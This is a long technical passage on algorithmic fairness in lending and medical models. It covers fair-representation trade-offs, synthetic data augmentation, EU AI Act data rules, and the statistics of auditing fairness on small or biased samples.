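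Whether a transformation helps depends on why the groups' features differ. In the shared-threshold example, scores were spread evenly from −2 to 2 in A, where people with scores above 0 repaid, and from −3 to 1 in B, where people with scores above −1 repaid. Transport lowers A's scores by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.5. Scores in both groups then range from −2.5 to 1.5, and people with scores above −0.5 repay, so a single threshold classifies everyone correctly and all the fairness criteria hold.

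Suppose instead that people in both groups repay if their original score is above 0. The base rates are then 1/2 in A and 1/4 in B, and a threshold of 0 makes no mistakes before the repair. After the repair, A's repayers score above −0.5 and B's above 0.5. A threshold of −0.5 wrongly approves a quarter of B, and a threshold of 0.5 wrongly refuses a quarter of A. Any threshold in between makes both kinds of error, and the two error rates still add up to 0.25, the difference in base rates.

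### The price of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that no method can do better. Starting from perfect decisions, each error adds or removes one approval. A group's approval rate therefore cannot differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. If both groups have the same approval rate q, then

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − q| + |p_B − q| ≥ |p_A − p_B|,

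where p_A and p_B are the base rates. With base rates of 1/2 and 1/3, the error rates add up to at least 0.167, so at least one group has an error rate of 8.3% or more. If the approval rates may differ by five points, the minimum sum falls to 0.117.

The bound doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. If B makes up 20% of applicants and all the errors fall on B, the overall error rate can be as low as 3.3%, which understates the harm to the smaller group. For a noisy problem, the bound may have no effect. The loan classifier with a 20% error rate in each group already has error rates that sum to 0.4, so the theorem does not show that parity would make it less accurate.

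Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. They trained neural networks whose internal features made sex hard to predict. As they trained the networks to hide sex more strongly, the gap in positive predictions fell from 18.9 points to 3.2 and then to 2.8, while the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 0.275 to 0.295 and then to 0.360. Most of the improvement in parity therefore came with a small loss of accuracy, but the last 0.4 points came with a much larger one.

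The bound can also reflect a fault in the sample. In the missing-positives sample, the base rates are 1/2 and 1/3, but in the target population both are 1/2. If the features reveal exactly who will repay, a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity in the population. On the sample, parity seems to require error rates that add up to at least 0.167. The missing records create this apparent trade-off, but a developer who enforces parity on the sample will still cause real mistakes.

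Zhao and Gordon also give a more favourable result, an upper bound on the difference between the groups' error rates. The bound is the sum of three terms: the noise in both groups, the distance between their feature distributions, and the difference between their best decision rules. A successful transformation removes the second term, but in the Adult experiment the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points.

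### Why no fixed transformation suits every task

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that a data owner cannot make every later classifier fair by transforming a dataset once, which some researchers had hoped was possible. The proof for demographic parity considers any rule that approves some people and refuses others. Such a rule must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, it approves everyone in the first group and no one in the second, which violates demographic parity. Transformed data that still permit such a rule therefore cannot guarantee demographic parity for every population.

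In one practical example, the training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch later has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. This change in ratio does not by itself break demographic parity, because parity compares the approval rates within each group. Parity fails if the branch attracts a different selection of people from each group than the training set contains.

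Missing positives can have the same effect. Suppose the loan classifier approves people above a cut-off on one score. In the target population, 50% of each group is above it, but in the missing-positives sample only 40% of B is. The analyst matches ranks on this sample and then approves the top 40% of each group. This approves 40% of applicants in A, but in B it approves everyone above the original cut-off, who make up 50% of actual applicants. The repaired data satisfy demographic parity, but the repair has created a ten-point gap in approval rates in the target population, where none existed before.

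Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even if the population stays the same. Suppose one company wants to predict loan repayment and another wants to predict insurance claims for the same people, and the groups' base rates differ for at least one of these outcomes. Lechner and colleagues prove that, unless the two outcomes always agree or always disagree, no transformation can allow perfect predictions of both and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier. Someone could use the perfect predictor of claims to predict repayment, or the reverse, so each predictor would have to satisfy equalized odds for the other outcome. Together, these requirements amount to equalized odds and predictive parity, which conflict when base rates differ.

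Predictive parity can fail even for a single task. A rule that approves everyone is possible on any transformed dataset, and its positive predictive value in each group is that group's base rate, which can differ between groups.

In the published version, *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, Lechner and Ben-David (2022) ask researchers to state the tasks and populations for which a guarantee holds. Several weaker guarantees still hold within such limits.

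If the features and group membership keep the same distribution, a transformation can guarantee approximate demographic parity for every later task. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) learn a transformation from one part of the data and use the rest to test whether the gap in approval rates could exceed a chosen limit. If the test fails, for instance because there are too few records, the program reports "No Solution Found" instead of releasing the data.

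Shen and colleagues cover more fairness criteria but fewer prediction tasks. They measure how well the transformed features predict group membership and how poorly they predict the outcome, and show that violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and a form of calibration are all at most a constant times the larger measure. The guarantee is therefore useful only for outcomes that the features predict well. Both measures can be zero only if the groups have equal base rates.

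Lechner and colleagues also define a weaker standard that requires only the most accurate classifiers to be fair, which gives up protection against people who want to discriminate. They prove that the same feature can make the most accurate classifier fairer when combined with some features and less fair when combined with others, so an analyst can't meet even this standard by approving features one by one.

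## Adding real or synthetic examples

Weighting and transformation use only the records an analyst already has. In the approved-only sample, neither method can show how often people in B with short credit histories would repay, so B's base rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

A few new records remove most of this uncertainty, but the lender has to accept some defaults to collect them. Suppose it picks 100 of those applicants at random and gives them loans, and 30 repay while 70 default. The repayment rate among people with short histories is then about 30%, with a margin of error of nine points. They make up half of B, so B's base rate is about 50%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points.

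### When more of the same data do not help

The 100 loans were informative because the lender chose the recipients in a new way. Another year of records under the old approval rule would again include nobody with a short history. More data can also make a faulty estimate look more trustworthy. B's true base rate is 1/2, but in the missing-positives sample of 1,500 records it appears to be 1/3, with a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. With 150,000 records collected the same way, the estimate would still be about 1/3, but the margin would shrink to 0.24 points.

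Adding records also helps little if the recorded features poorly predict the outcome for the group. Chen and colleagues would say that extra records reduce variance but not noise. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, cite research showing that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. A lender that relies on these scores may gain more from adding a new feature, such as rent payments, than from adding the scores of more applicants.

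### Dividing a sampling budget

Fallah and colleagues also ask how to divide a fixed number of new records between two groups when one linear model must serve both. The model predicts a number, such as the fraction of a loan that someone will repay, and a group's error is its average squared error. The decision-maker gives weight w to B's error and 1 − w to A's. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in a group's outcomes, and n its number of records. If the features vary equally in both groups, and the analyst already knows how they vary, the best split is

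n_B / n_A = wσ_B / ((1 − w)σ_A).

A group whose features vary more should get a larger share than this.

Suppose B makes up 20% of applicants, so the lender sets w = 0.2, and B's outcomes are twice as noisy as A's. The ratio of B's records to A's should be (0.2 × 2) / (0.8 × 1) = 1/2, so a third of the records should come from B. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 records. The last column gives the extra error from estimating the model with limited data, as a percentage of that error when records follow population shares.

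| Split | Records from A | Records from B | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 800 | 200 | 100% |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Best split | 667 | 333 | 90% |

When the groups appear in the data in proportion to their population shares, adding one record from B reduces the extra error four times as much as adding one from A. At the best split, adding a record from either group reduces it by the same amount.

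A developer can sample more of B without giving its errors more weight if it weights the records back to the intended shares. If it pooled the 1,000 records without doing so, B would have a third of the influence on the model instead of a fifth. The best split does not narrow the gap between the groups in this example. Both groups use the same model and their features vary equally, so the expected extra error is the same for each, and B's outcomes remain noisier however many records the lender collects.

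The advice changes if the analyst does not know how the features vary. Each group has its own best linear model, and the shared model is a compromise between the two that depends on the spread of features in each group. A poor estimate of that spread shifts the compromise, which adds an error that grows with the square of the difference between the two groups' models. Fallah and colleagues' bound on this error is smallest when the groups have equal numbers of records, provided that extreme feature values are about equally common in both. A lender that kept every application knows the spread and can use the formula above, but one without those files should collect closer to equal numbers from each group if their best models differ a lot. The bounds hold only up to constant factors, so they give the direction of this adjustment but not its exact size.

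Limited data can also shift errors from one group to the other. This shift shrinks as 1/√n, while the weighted total of the extra error shrinks as 1/n, so quadrupling both samples cuts the total to a quarter but only halves the shift. Fallah and colleagues measure fairness by the difference in squared error, not by equal opportunity, but they find the same kinds of error in logistic regression.

### Two routes to an equal-opportunity gap

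If new people are too expensive to reach, a developer can add synthetic records, which describe people who do not exist. A program called a generator learns the pattern of the real records and produces similar ones. One simple generator, SMOTE, creates a new record at a random point on the line between a real record and a near neighbour with the same outcome. ADASYN works similarly but adds more records where positives and negatives are hard to separate. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic records in many small steps.

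Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, study when adding synthetic records brings a model closer to equal opportunity. Their classifier does not use group membership. They divide the data into four cells, the positives and negatives of each group, and show that imbalance between the cells can create a gap in true positive rates in two ways.

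**Unequal base rates.** Take the missing-positives sample, where A's odds of repaying are 1 and B's are 1/2. Matching B's base rate to A's requires twice as many positives in B. Among applicants with a given set of features, this multiplies the odds of repaying by

1 + (OR − 1)ω,

where OR is A's odds divided by B's, here 2, and ω is B's share of the positives with those features. Suppose these applicants appear to have a 40% chance of repaying, or odds of 0.67. If ω is 0.6, the odds rise to 1.07 and the model approves them. If ω is 0.2, they rise only to 0.8 and the model still refuses them.

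A model trained on the original sample therefore refuses some repayers whom it would approve after balancing. Suppose 40 of them are from B and 80 are from A. Refusing them lowers the true positive rate by eight points for B, which has 500 positives, but by only two points for A, which has 4,000, so the gap grows by six points. The theorem assumes that B's share of the positives just below the cut-off is larger than its share of all positives, as in this example, and that B's true positive rate is no higher than A's after balancing.

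Unequal group sizes can also create a gap, even when base rates are equal. Suppose that among applicants with the same features, 40% of those in group A would repay and 70% of those in group B would. If 80% of these applicants are from A, their pooled chance of repaying is 46% and the model refuses them. With equal numbers from each group, the chance is 55% and the model approves them. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the gap grows at least in proportion to the amount by which A's share exceeds one half.

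This result requires B's members to be more likely to repay than A's members with the same features, at least just below the cut-off. If they are less likely to repay, adding records of B makes the model stricter. The proof also assumes that positives are spread smoothly over the range of chances below the cut-off. They were not in the earlier shared-threshold example, so B's share made no difference there until it passed one half.

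### What full balancing does

The simplest remedy is full balancing, which adds synthetic records until all four cells are as large as the largest. For the missing-positives sample, this means adding 3,500 positives and 3,000 negatives to group B, so about four fifths of B's records would be synthetic.

Ma and colleagues prove that full balancing narrows the gap if its benefit exceeds a penalty for the generator's errors. They measure these errors by the total variation distance between real and synthetic records in each cell, giving more weight to cells that receive more synthetic records. The penalty grows with the square root of the weighted average distance, so halving the penalty requires cutting that distance to a quarter.

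Full balancing does not reproduce the target population. The theory assumes that the real records are a fair sample and changes their proportions on purpose, which may make the model less accurate for the population as a whole. Applied to the three faulty loan samples, the method would have different effects:

- In the random-loss sample, it would enlarge B without changing its base rate.
- In the missing-positives sample, it would restore B's base rate without any estimate of β, but only because half of B would in fact repay.
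- In the approved-only sample, it would produce thousands of new records of B, all with long credit histories.

A gap can remain even with a perfect generator, because balancing, like reweighting, does not change the features of the people in each cell. As the real sample grows and the generator improves, the gap approaches what it would be with perfectly balanced data, which can still be above zero.

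### Choosing how many records to add

Ma and colleagues therefore propose a search called ACASA (Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation), which decides how many synthetic records each cell should get:

1. Start with no synthetic records and divide the real data into several parts.
2. Try adding a set amount to one cell at a time, or removing some of what an earlier step added.
3. For each option, train a model with one part of the real data held out, and measure its true positive rates and accuracy on that part. Repeat for every part and average the results.
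4. Discard any option that loses too much accuracy compared with no synthetic records.
5. Adopt the remaining option with the smallest gap, and repeat until the improvements become negligible. Before stopping, check other nearby combinations.

They also bound how far the chosen amounts can be from the best ones. The bound depends on the smallest cell in any part of the data, so the search is least reliable for the groups that most need it. If 30 positives in B are split evenly across three parts, each part has ten, and changing one decision moves the true positive rate measured on that part by ten percentage points.

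In their main simulation, the training data had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. They trained logistic regressions on 15 features and tested them on data with equal numbers of examples in all four combinations of group and label, averaging over 200 runs. ACASA could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on the held-out data.

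| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Full balancing with weights | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Full balancing with ADASYN | 0.206 | 75.8% |
| ACASA with weights | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |
| ACASA with ADASYN | 0.153 | 75.2% |

Choosing the amounts well mattered more than using synthetic records. With weights alone, ACASA left a gap seven points smaller than full balancing did. Replacing weights with SMOTE under full balancing narrowed the gap by two points. Even the best method left a gap of more than 14 points. The accuracy figures are also somewhat too favorable to balancing, because the test data were balanced too.

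The reason SMOTE does better than weights is not obvious. With unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding synthetic records has the same effect as weighting the cells, and SMOTE uses no outside information. The simulated features included extreme values, and SMOTE may help by diluting their influence with new records placed between real ones. The theorems do not explain the result, because they assume a small total variation distance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that SMOTE may violate this assumption, since its records all lie on line segments between real ones.

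In other simulations, as the number of positives in group B fell from 1,500 to 30, the gap under ordinary training first widened and then narrowed. It narrowed because the model was missing more and more positives in both groups. Full balancing usually gave a smaller gap, but its results became unstable when B had very few positives. They also became unstable as group B shrank towards 60 people in a sample of 6,000.

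They also tested the methods on the COMPAS data, with men and women as the groups, using weights, SMOTE and a diffusion model. Full balancing narrowed the gap with all three, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. Under the accuracy limit, the diffusion model ended with about the same gap as SMOTE, which is much simpler. However, when the researchers then set separate cut-offs for men and women to limit the gap, models trained on fully balanced data sometimes predicted worse than models trained on the original data.

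### What a generator can learn from a few records

A generator fitted to a small group reproduces the sampling error in that group's data. Suppose a lender has 30 repayers from group B. Their average income will typically differ from the true average by about 0.18 standard deviations (1/√30). If a generator matches these 30 people and produces 3,000 synthetic repayers, the synthetic average will be off by about the same amount. An analyst who treated the synthetic repayers as real people would expect an error of only 0.018, a tenth as large.

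Gaps in the sample persist too. If everyone in B has at least five years of credit history, every record that SMOTE places between two of them also has at least five. A more flexible generator might produce shorter histories, but it would have no evidence about which people with short histories repay. Synthetic examples also reproduce wrong labels. In the earlier example, half of B's 1,000 repayers had negative labels and made up a third of B's recorded negatives, so about a third of the synthetic negatives would resemble people who repay.

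Outside data can fill such gaps. Ma and colleagues note that a generator already trained on other data may add information that reweighting existing examples cannot. An image generator trained on many images of people with dark skin may render skin tone and lighting well, but it can show how a tumour looks on dark skin only if its training images included enough such tumours. Fitting a generator only to the few images of the darkest skin type in Fitzpatrick 17k would not supply the missing cases.

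Records from another lender or hospital carry a similar risk, since the same features may predict different outcomes there. To check, the developer needs some real records of the group that were not used to train the generator. Records without outcomes can also help. In Fallah and colleagues' setting, a large set of applications without repayment data is enough to show how features vary in each group, which removes one source of error from the shared model.

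### The EU's rules on training data

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine. Under Article 10, training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. The companies that develop these systems, called providers, must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Article 10 sets no minimum group share or number of records. A sample can match each group's share of the population and still have the wrong base rates, so matching shares may not be enough.

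*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these requirements, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

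Looking for bias often requires knowing who belongs to which group, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health and some other sensitive characteristics. Sex and age are not on that list. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The same permission covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, but the article does not require them to look for bias. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test.

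Article 4a also requires that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias effectively. A provider could often show this for synthetic records, since a generator fitted to a faulty sample cannot be used to identify whom the sample leaves out. The provider may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so the exception does not help hospitals or lenders pool their records. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it may need to collect them again for a later check.

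## Checking a repaired model when the test data are also biased

Developers usually check a model on test data, which are records held back from training. These normally come from the same faulty sample, so a good fairness score on them may mean little. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bank that checks its loan model on held-out repayment records, all from people it approved. They reviewed 14 commonly used fairness datasets that involve a concrete decision and judged that 85% had some form of selection bias.

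Repairing the test data in the same way as the training data does not provide an independent check. If an analyst wrongly believes that half of group B's positives are missing and doubles the weight of those present in both datasets, both will have the same wrong base rate for B.

Test data can contain too few members of a group, or members who don't represent it. Suppose the developer holds back 30% of the random-loss sample for testing. This test set includes 150 people from B, of whom 75 would repay. They are a fair sample of B, so the measured rates are right on average but imprecise. If the developer instead holds back 30% of the approved-only sample, the test set includes 300 people from B, but all of them have long credit histories, so the measured rates can be wrong even on average.

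### How precise a measured rate is

If a model has a true positive rate of t on m positives, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(t(1 − t)/m).

For a true positive rate of 0.8, the margin of error is ±0.18 with 20 positives, ±0.09 with 75 and ±0.02 with 2,000. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, points out that a group's negatives do not narrow this margin. If 5% of patients have a disease, a test set needs 400 patients from a group to include about 20 positives.

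The uncertainty in the gap between two groups' rates comes mostly from the less precise rate. Even with 2,000 positives in A, having only 20 in B leaves a margin of about ±0.18 on the gap. If the true rates are 0.80 and 0.75, a developer needs about 1,100 positives from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Roy and colleagues note that an audit may find no disparity for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group is too small to reveal one. They built artificial data on 16 diseases and grouped the patients in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. The number of significant findings for each grouping correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap between its groups. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. The number of significant findings therefore depended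 on group size as well as the size of the disparity.

The number of records can also overstate how much evidence there is. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true positive rates by race uses 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in the other. Repeat visits by one patient usually add less information than visits by different patients. The same study ran models under different numerical settings and checked whether this changed which ones met a fairness limit of 0.05. The result changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval contained the limit, and in none of the other 43.

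### Tests that adapt to group size

Many audits report a disparity whenever the measured gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, whether the group has ten people or ten thousand. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) instead test whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. They focus on demographic parity and compare each group's approval rate with that of everyone else.

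For large groups, they use a Wald test. It calculates a 95% interval from a formula like the one above and reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero. The test fails for small groups. If a model refuses both members of a group of two, then t(1 − t) is zero, and the formula includes no uncertainty about the group's approval rate.

Their method therefore switches to a Bayesian test if there are fewer than 30 approvals or fewer than 30 refusals, either in the group or among everyone else. This test starts by treating all approval rates as equally plausible, then uses the observed counts to update how plausible each rate is. It draws many pairs of plausible rates, one for the group and one for everyone else, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

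The table gives intervals for the gap in predictions of high income on the Adult census data. A negative gap means the group receives fewer such predictions.

| Group | Members | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.20 to −0.19 | −0.19 to 0.49 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.27 to 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.18 to −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.12 |
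| Black people | 1,522 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.13 to −0.10 |

The Wald test would indicate a disparity based on data from only two girls. For the two larger groups, the tests lead to the same conclusion. Resampling the data, another common way to obtain intervals, gave the same misleading result as the Wald test for the group of two.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate resolution limits, which show how extreme a small group's results must be before the test can detect a disparity. If a lender refuses 30% of applicants overall, the test can detect a disparity in a group of ten only when at least six are refused. The minimum rises to eight when the overall refusal rate is 40%, and to nine when it is 50%.

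If the lender refuses 90% of applicants, no result from a group of fewer than 35 people can show that the group is at a disadvantage. Even if the model refuses all n members of a group, the lower end of the Bayesian interval for the group's refusal rate is 0.025^(1/(n + 1)), which first exceeds 0.9 when n is 35.

These limits describe the most extreme results possible. Detecting more realistic disparities requires larger groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) illustrates this with artificial data in which a group's true positive rate was 15 percentage points below the reference rate of 0.85. A similar test detected this gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 positives and about 95% when it had 120. In a related experiment, the test also reported a gap for about 7% of groups that had no gap, so with 5 positives it detected a real gap hardly more often than it reported a false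 one.

### Combined groups

A model can treat women and older people fairly on average but still treat older women unfairly. Checking for this requires much more data. Suppose a test set has 10,000 people, of whom 10% belong to one ethnic group, half are women and 20% are over 60. If these traits are unrelated, the test set includes about 100 older women of that ethnicity. With a base rate of 20%, only 20 of them are positives, so the margin for their true positive rate is back to about ±0.18.

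The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are combined. The COMPAS data that Ferrara and colleagues used have six ethnic categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations. Two of them, Asian women under 25 and Native American women under 25, have no members. An auditor who tests 36 groups at the 5% level will flag about two disparities on average even if none exist. Dividing the 5% by 36 prevents most of these false alarms, but it increases the margin of error for a rate of 0.8 on 20 positives from ±0.18 to about ±0.29.

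Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that checking small combined groups is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. An auditor who demands strong evidence will rarely find a disparity in the smallest groups, even if the model serves them badly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such cases as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data, merge similar groups, or look at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the institution makes its decisions. Merging groups makes the estimate more precise but can hide a disparity that affects only one of them.

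### When the test data contain the wrong people

A margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. In the held-out part of the approved-only sample, the loan classifier's true positive rate for B is about 0.93, with a margin of ±0.035. The rate in the target population is 0.80, far outside that interval. Similarly, the stop-and-frisk model satisfied equal opportunity on police records, but Kallus and Zhou estimate that it did not in the city.

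The table shows which criteria keep their value, apart from chance variation, when an evaluator measures a fixed model on a faulty sample. The middle column assumes some of a group's positives are missing at random. "No" means the measured value can be wrong.

| Criterion | Proportional under-representation | Label-dependent under-representation | Feature-dependent selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes. The remaining people are a fair sample of the group. | No. The missing people had an above-average chance of approval. | No. Features that affect selection often affect approval too. |
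| Equal opportunity | Yes. The remaining positives are a fair sample of the group's positives. | Yes. Positives are missing at random, so the rest are still typical. | No. Recorded positives may score higher than missing ones. |
| Equalized odds | Yes. Both the positives and the negatives are fair samples. | Yes. The positives are still typical, and no negatives are missing. | No. Recorded negatives may also have unusual scores. |
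| Predictive parity | Yes. The approved people are a fair sample of those the model would approve. | No. Repayers are missing from the approved people, but defaulters are not. | No. The mix of strong and borderline approvals can change. |
| Calibration within groups | Yes. The people with each score are a fair sample. | No. The fraction of positives at each score is too low. | Only if recorded and missing people with the same score repay equally often. |

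When a sample is missing some of a group's positive cases, the group's average score is also lower. Favier and colleagues found that this can make a correct model look unfair.

The condition for calibration matters because one score can cover different kinds of people. Suppose half of the people in B who score 0.6 have a 70% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance, so the score is calibrated in the population. If an earlier lender approved only those with the better chance, 70% of the recorded people with that score will repay, rather than 60%.

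Fawkes and colleagues ranked the criteria differently, with demographic parity the most robust and predictive parity the most fragile. They calculated how far each measure could move under limited amounts of selection bias, wrong labels, and bias from other policies that affect outcomes, such as the interest rate on a loan. But in the table, equal opportunity is robust to the loss of positives, while demographic parity is not. The middle column covers only records that go missing at random within each outcome, whereas the Fawkes ranking covers several faults, including wrong labels, which cannot affect demographic parity.

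### Separating the model from the population and the selection

Even with representative test data and the best possible model, performance can differ between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* uses causal diagrams to identify possible reasons. A disaggregated evaluation measures a model separately for each group. The diagrams have arrows between a person's features and outcome, and they show how each relates to group membership. Another point in the diagram, S, represents whether a record enters the data:

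- An arrow to S from group alone represents proportional under-representation.
- Arrows from group and outcome represent label-dependent under-representation.
- Arrows from features, with or without group, represent feature-dependent selection.

A model's accuracy can differ between groups even on a representative test set with no selection. Suppose a lender approves applicants with steady incomes, 90% of whom repay, and refuses those with irregular incomes, 60% of whom would default. These rates are the same in groups A and B, but 80% of A and only 20% of B have steady incomes. The lender's decisions are therefore right for 84% of A and 66% of B. This gap comes entirely from the different mix of incomes in each group.

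The study proposes a controlled evaluation to detect this. The evaluator weights the whole population so that its mix of incomes matches B's, then subtracts the model's accuracy on this weighted population from its accuracy on B. Both are 66% here, so the difference is zero. Suppose instead that only half of B's applicants with irregular incomes would default. If A has 8,000 applicants and B has 2,000, accuracy is 58% for B and 62% for the weighted population. This four-point difference shows that income predicts repayment differently in the two groups.

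Which variable to match depends on the diagram. Matching features works if they predict outcomes in the same way in every group. If a disease causes the same symptoms in everyone but is more common in one group, the evaluator should match outcomes instead. Both methods assume that the model does not use group membership. If the model does use it, and its predictions are the best possible for each group, matching the scores explains the gap.

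In Californian census data, the features explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when used to predict income than when used to predict enrolment in public health insurance. Adding group membership improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

A bad model can also have a controlled difference of zero. A lender that refused everyone with a steady income would make the same mistakes in both groups, so the difference would be zero. The method therefore cannot rule out a poor fit caused by scarce records of B.

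Selection bias can make both ordinary and controlled comparisons invalid. In one of the study's simulations, the sample kept 80% of each group's negatives, but only 50% of one group's positives and 25% of the other's. By the retention formula, people with a true 50% chance of a positive outcome appear to have a 38% chance in the first group and a 24% chance in the second. A model that learns these probabilities looks calibrated on the selected records, but it underestimates both groups' chances in the population, by different amounts. If selection depends only on the outcome, the best model that uses group membership is wrong by the same amount in each group, so people with equal scores still have equal chances of a positive outcome, although those chances differ from their scores.

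### Bounding the effect of selection

An evaluator who cannot observe outcomes in the target population may still be able to estimate how badly a model could perform there. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give a method that needs three kinds of data:

- complete records for the people in the biased sample;
- individual records from the target population for a few traits that affect selection, such as age and income;
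- the average and variance of the other variables in the target population.

The method assumes that the traits identified as affecting selection fully explain who enters the sample, and that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of entering it. The approved-only loan sample would violate the second assumption.

The bound is

loss in the target population ≤ average over the sample of (w × φ × loss),

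where loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The weight w is the frequency of a person's known traits in the target population divided by their frequency in the sample. The factor φ allows for traits whose detailed distribution in the target population is unknown. It compares the probability of the person's features and outcome under the least favourable value of those traits with their probability in the sample, among people with the same known traits.

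For example, suppose disability affects who visits a hospital, but the evaluator does not know how common disability is at each age in the target population. Among patients of one age, the model is wrong for 30% of those with a disability and 10% of the rest. If 10% of these patients have a disability, the error rate is 12%. The bound for this age group is 30%, which would be the error rate if everyone had a disability. With more features, the method takes the worst case separately for each combination of features and outcome, so the bound can be higher than the error rate for any real mix of patients.

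A program finds the unknown traits by weighting the sample to match the target population's averages and variances, and selecting the variables that matter for the match. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating selection into a smaller sample. In 97% of tests, the true loss did not exceed the bound by more than a small tolerance. The next best method, which weighted records only by the known traits, gave a high enough figure in 82%. This comparison favours the new method because the others estimate the loss itself rather than an upper bound on it, and a good estimate will often be slightly too low.

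The bound was usually fairly tight. It exceeded the true loss by 0.06 on average and by no more than 0.17 in 95% of tests. The loss was log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened. For comparison, a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

They also applied the bound to real selection in MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one US hospital, with All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the actual increase in loss. For deaths in hospital, it indicated that a model might perform worse outside the hospital, but All of Us lacked the data to check. All of Us participants are volunteers, so even a result that is correct for them may not apply to the whole country.

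This bound does not yet provide a fairness test because it covers average loss across the population. Liu and colleagues leave bounds for separate groups to future work. Upper bounds for each group would not be enough to limit the gap between groups, because the gap also depends on how low each group's loss could be. Small samples can also make the estimated bound too low because they may miss some kinds of people entirely, which is likely to be a worse problem for an under-represented group.

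### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should first specify the target population, though Fawkes and colleagues point out that choosing one can be difficult. If women avoid a company because of its history of discrimination, its hiring may look fair among the people who apply but not among everyone qualified for the job. The test data may also leave out part of the target population. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) acknowledges that its comparisons are valid for the users it includes but may not generalize to the full user base.

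The report should also explain how the evaluator thinks people entered the data and what supports that view. For each group, it should give the numbers of positives and negatives, the measured rates with their intervals, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat the analysis under other plausible assumptions. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this for organizations that hold people's group membership and the model's inputs in separate datasets. It calculates fairness measures for every combined dataset consistent with the available information and reports the range. The same approach works for missing records. The table applies it to group B, using the missing-positives sample as test data. Group A has a true positive rate of 0.80, a positive predictive value of 0.80 and an approval rate of 50%.

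| Assumption about B's positives | True positive rate | Positive predictive value | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None are missing | 0.80 | 0.67 | 40% |
| A quarter are missing at random | 0.80 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Half are missing at random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Half are missing, for unknown reasons | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.82 | 30% to 55% |

With 500 recorded positives, the sampling error in B's true positive rate is only about ±0.035. But if positives are not missing at random, the model might refuse all 500 of the missing ones, and B's true positive rate could be half of A's.
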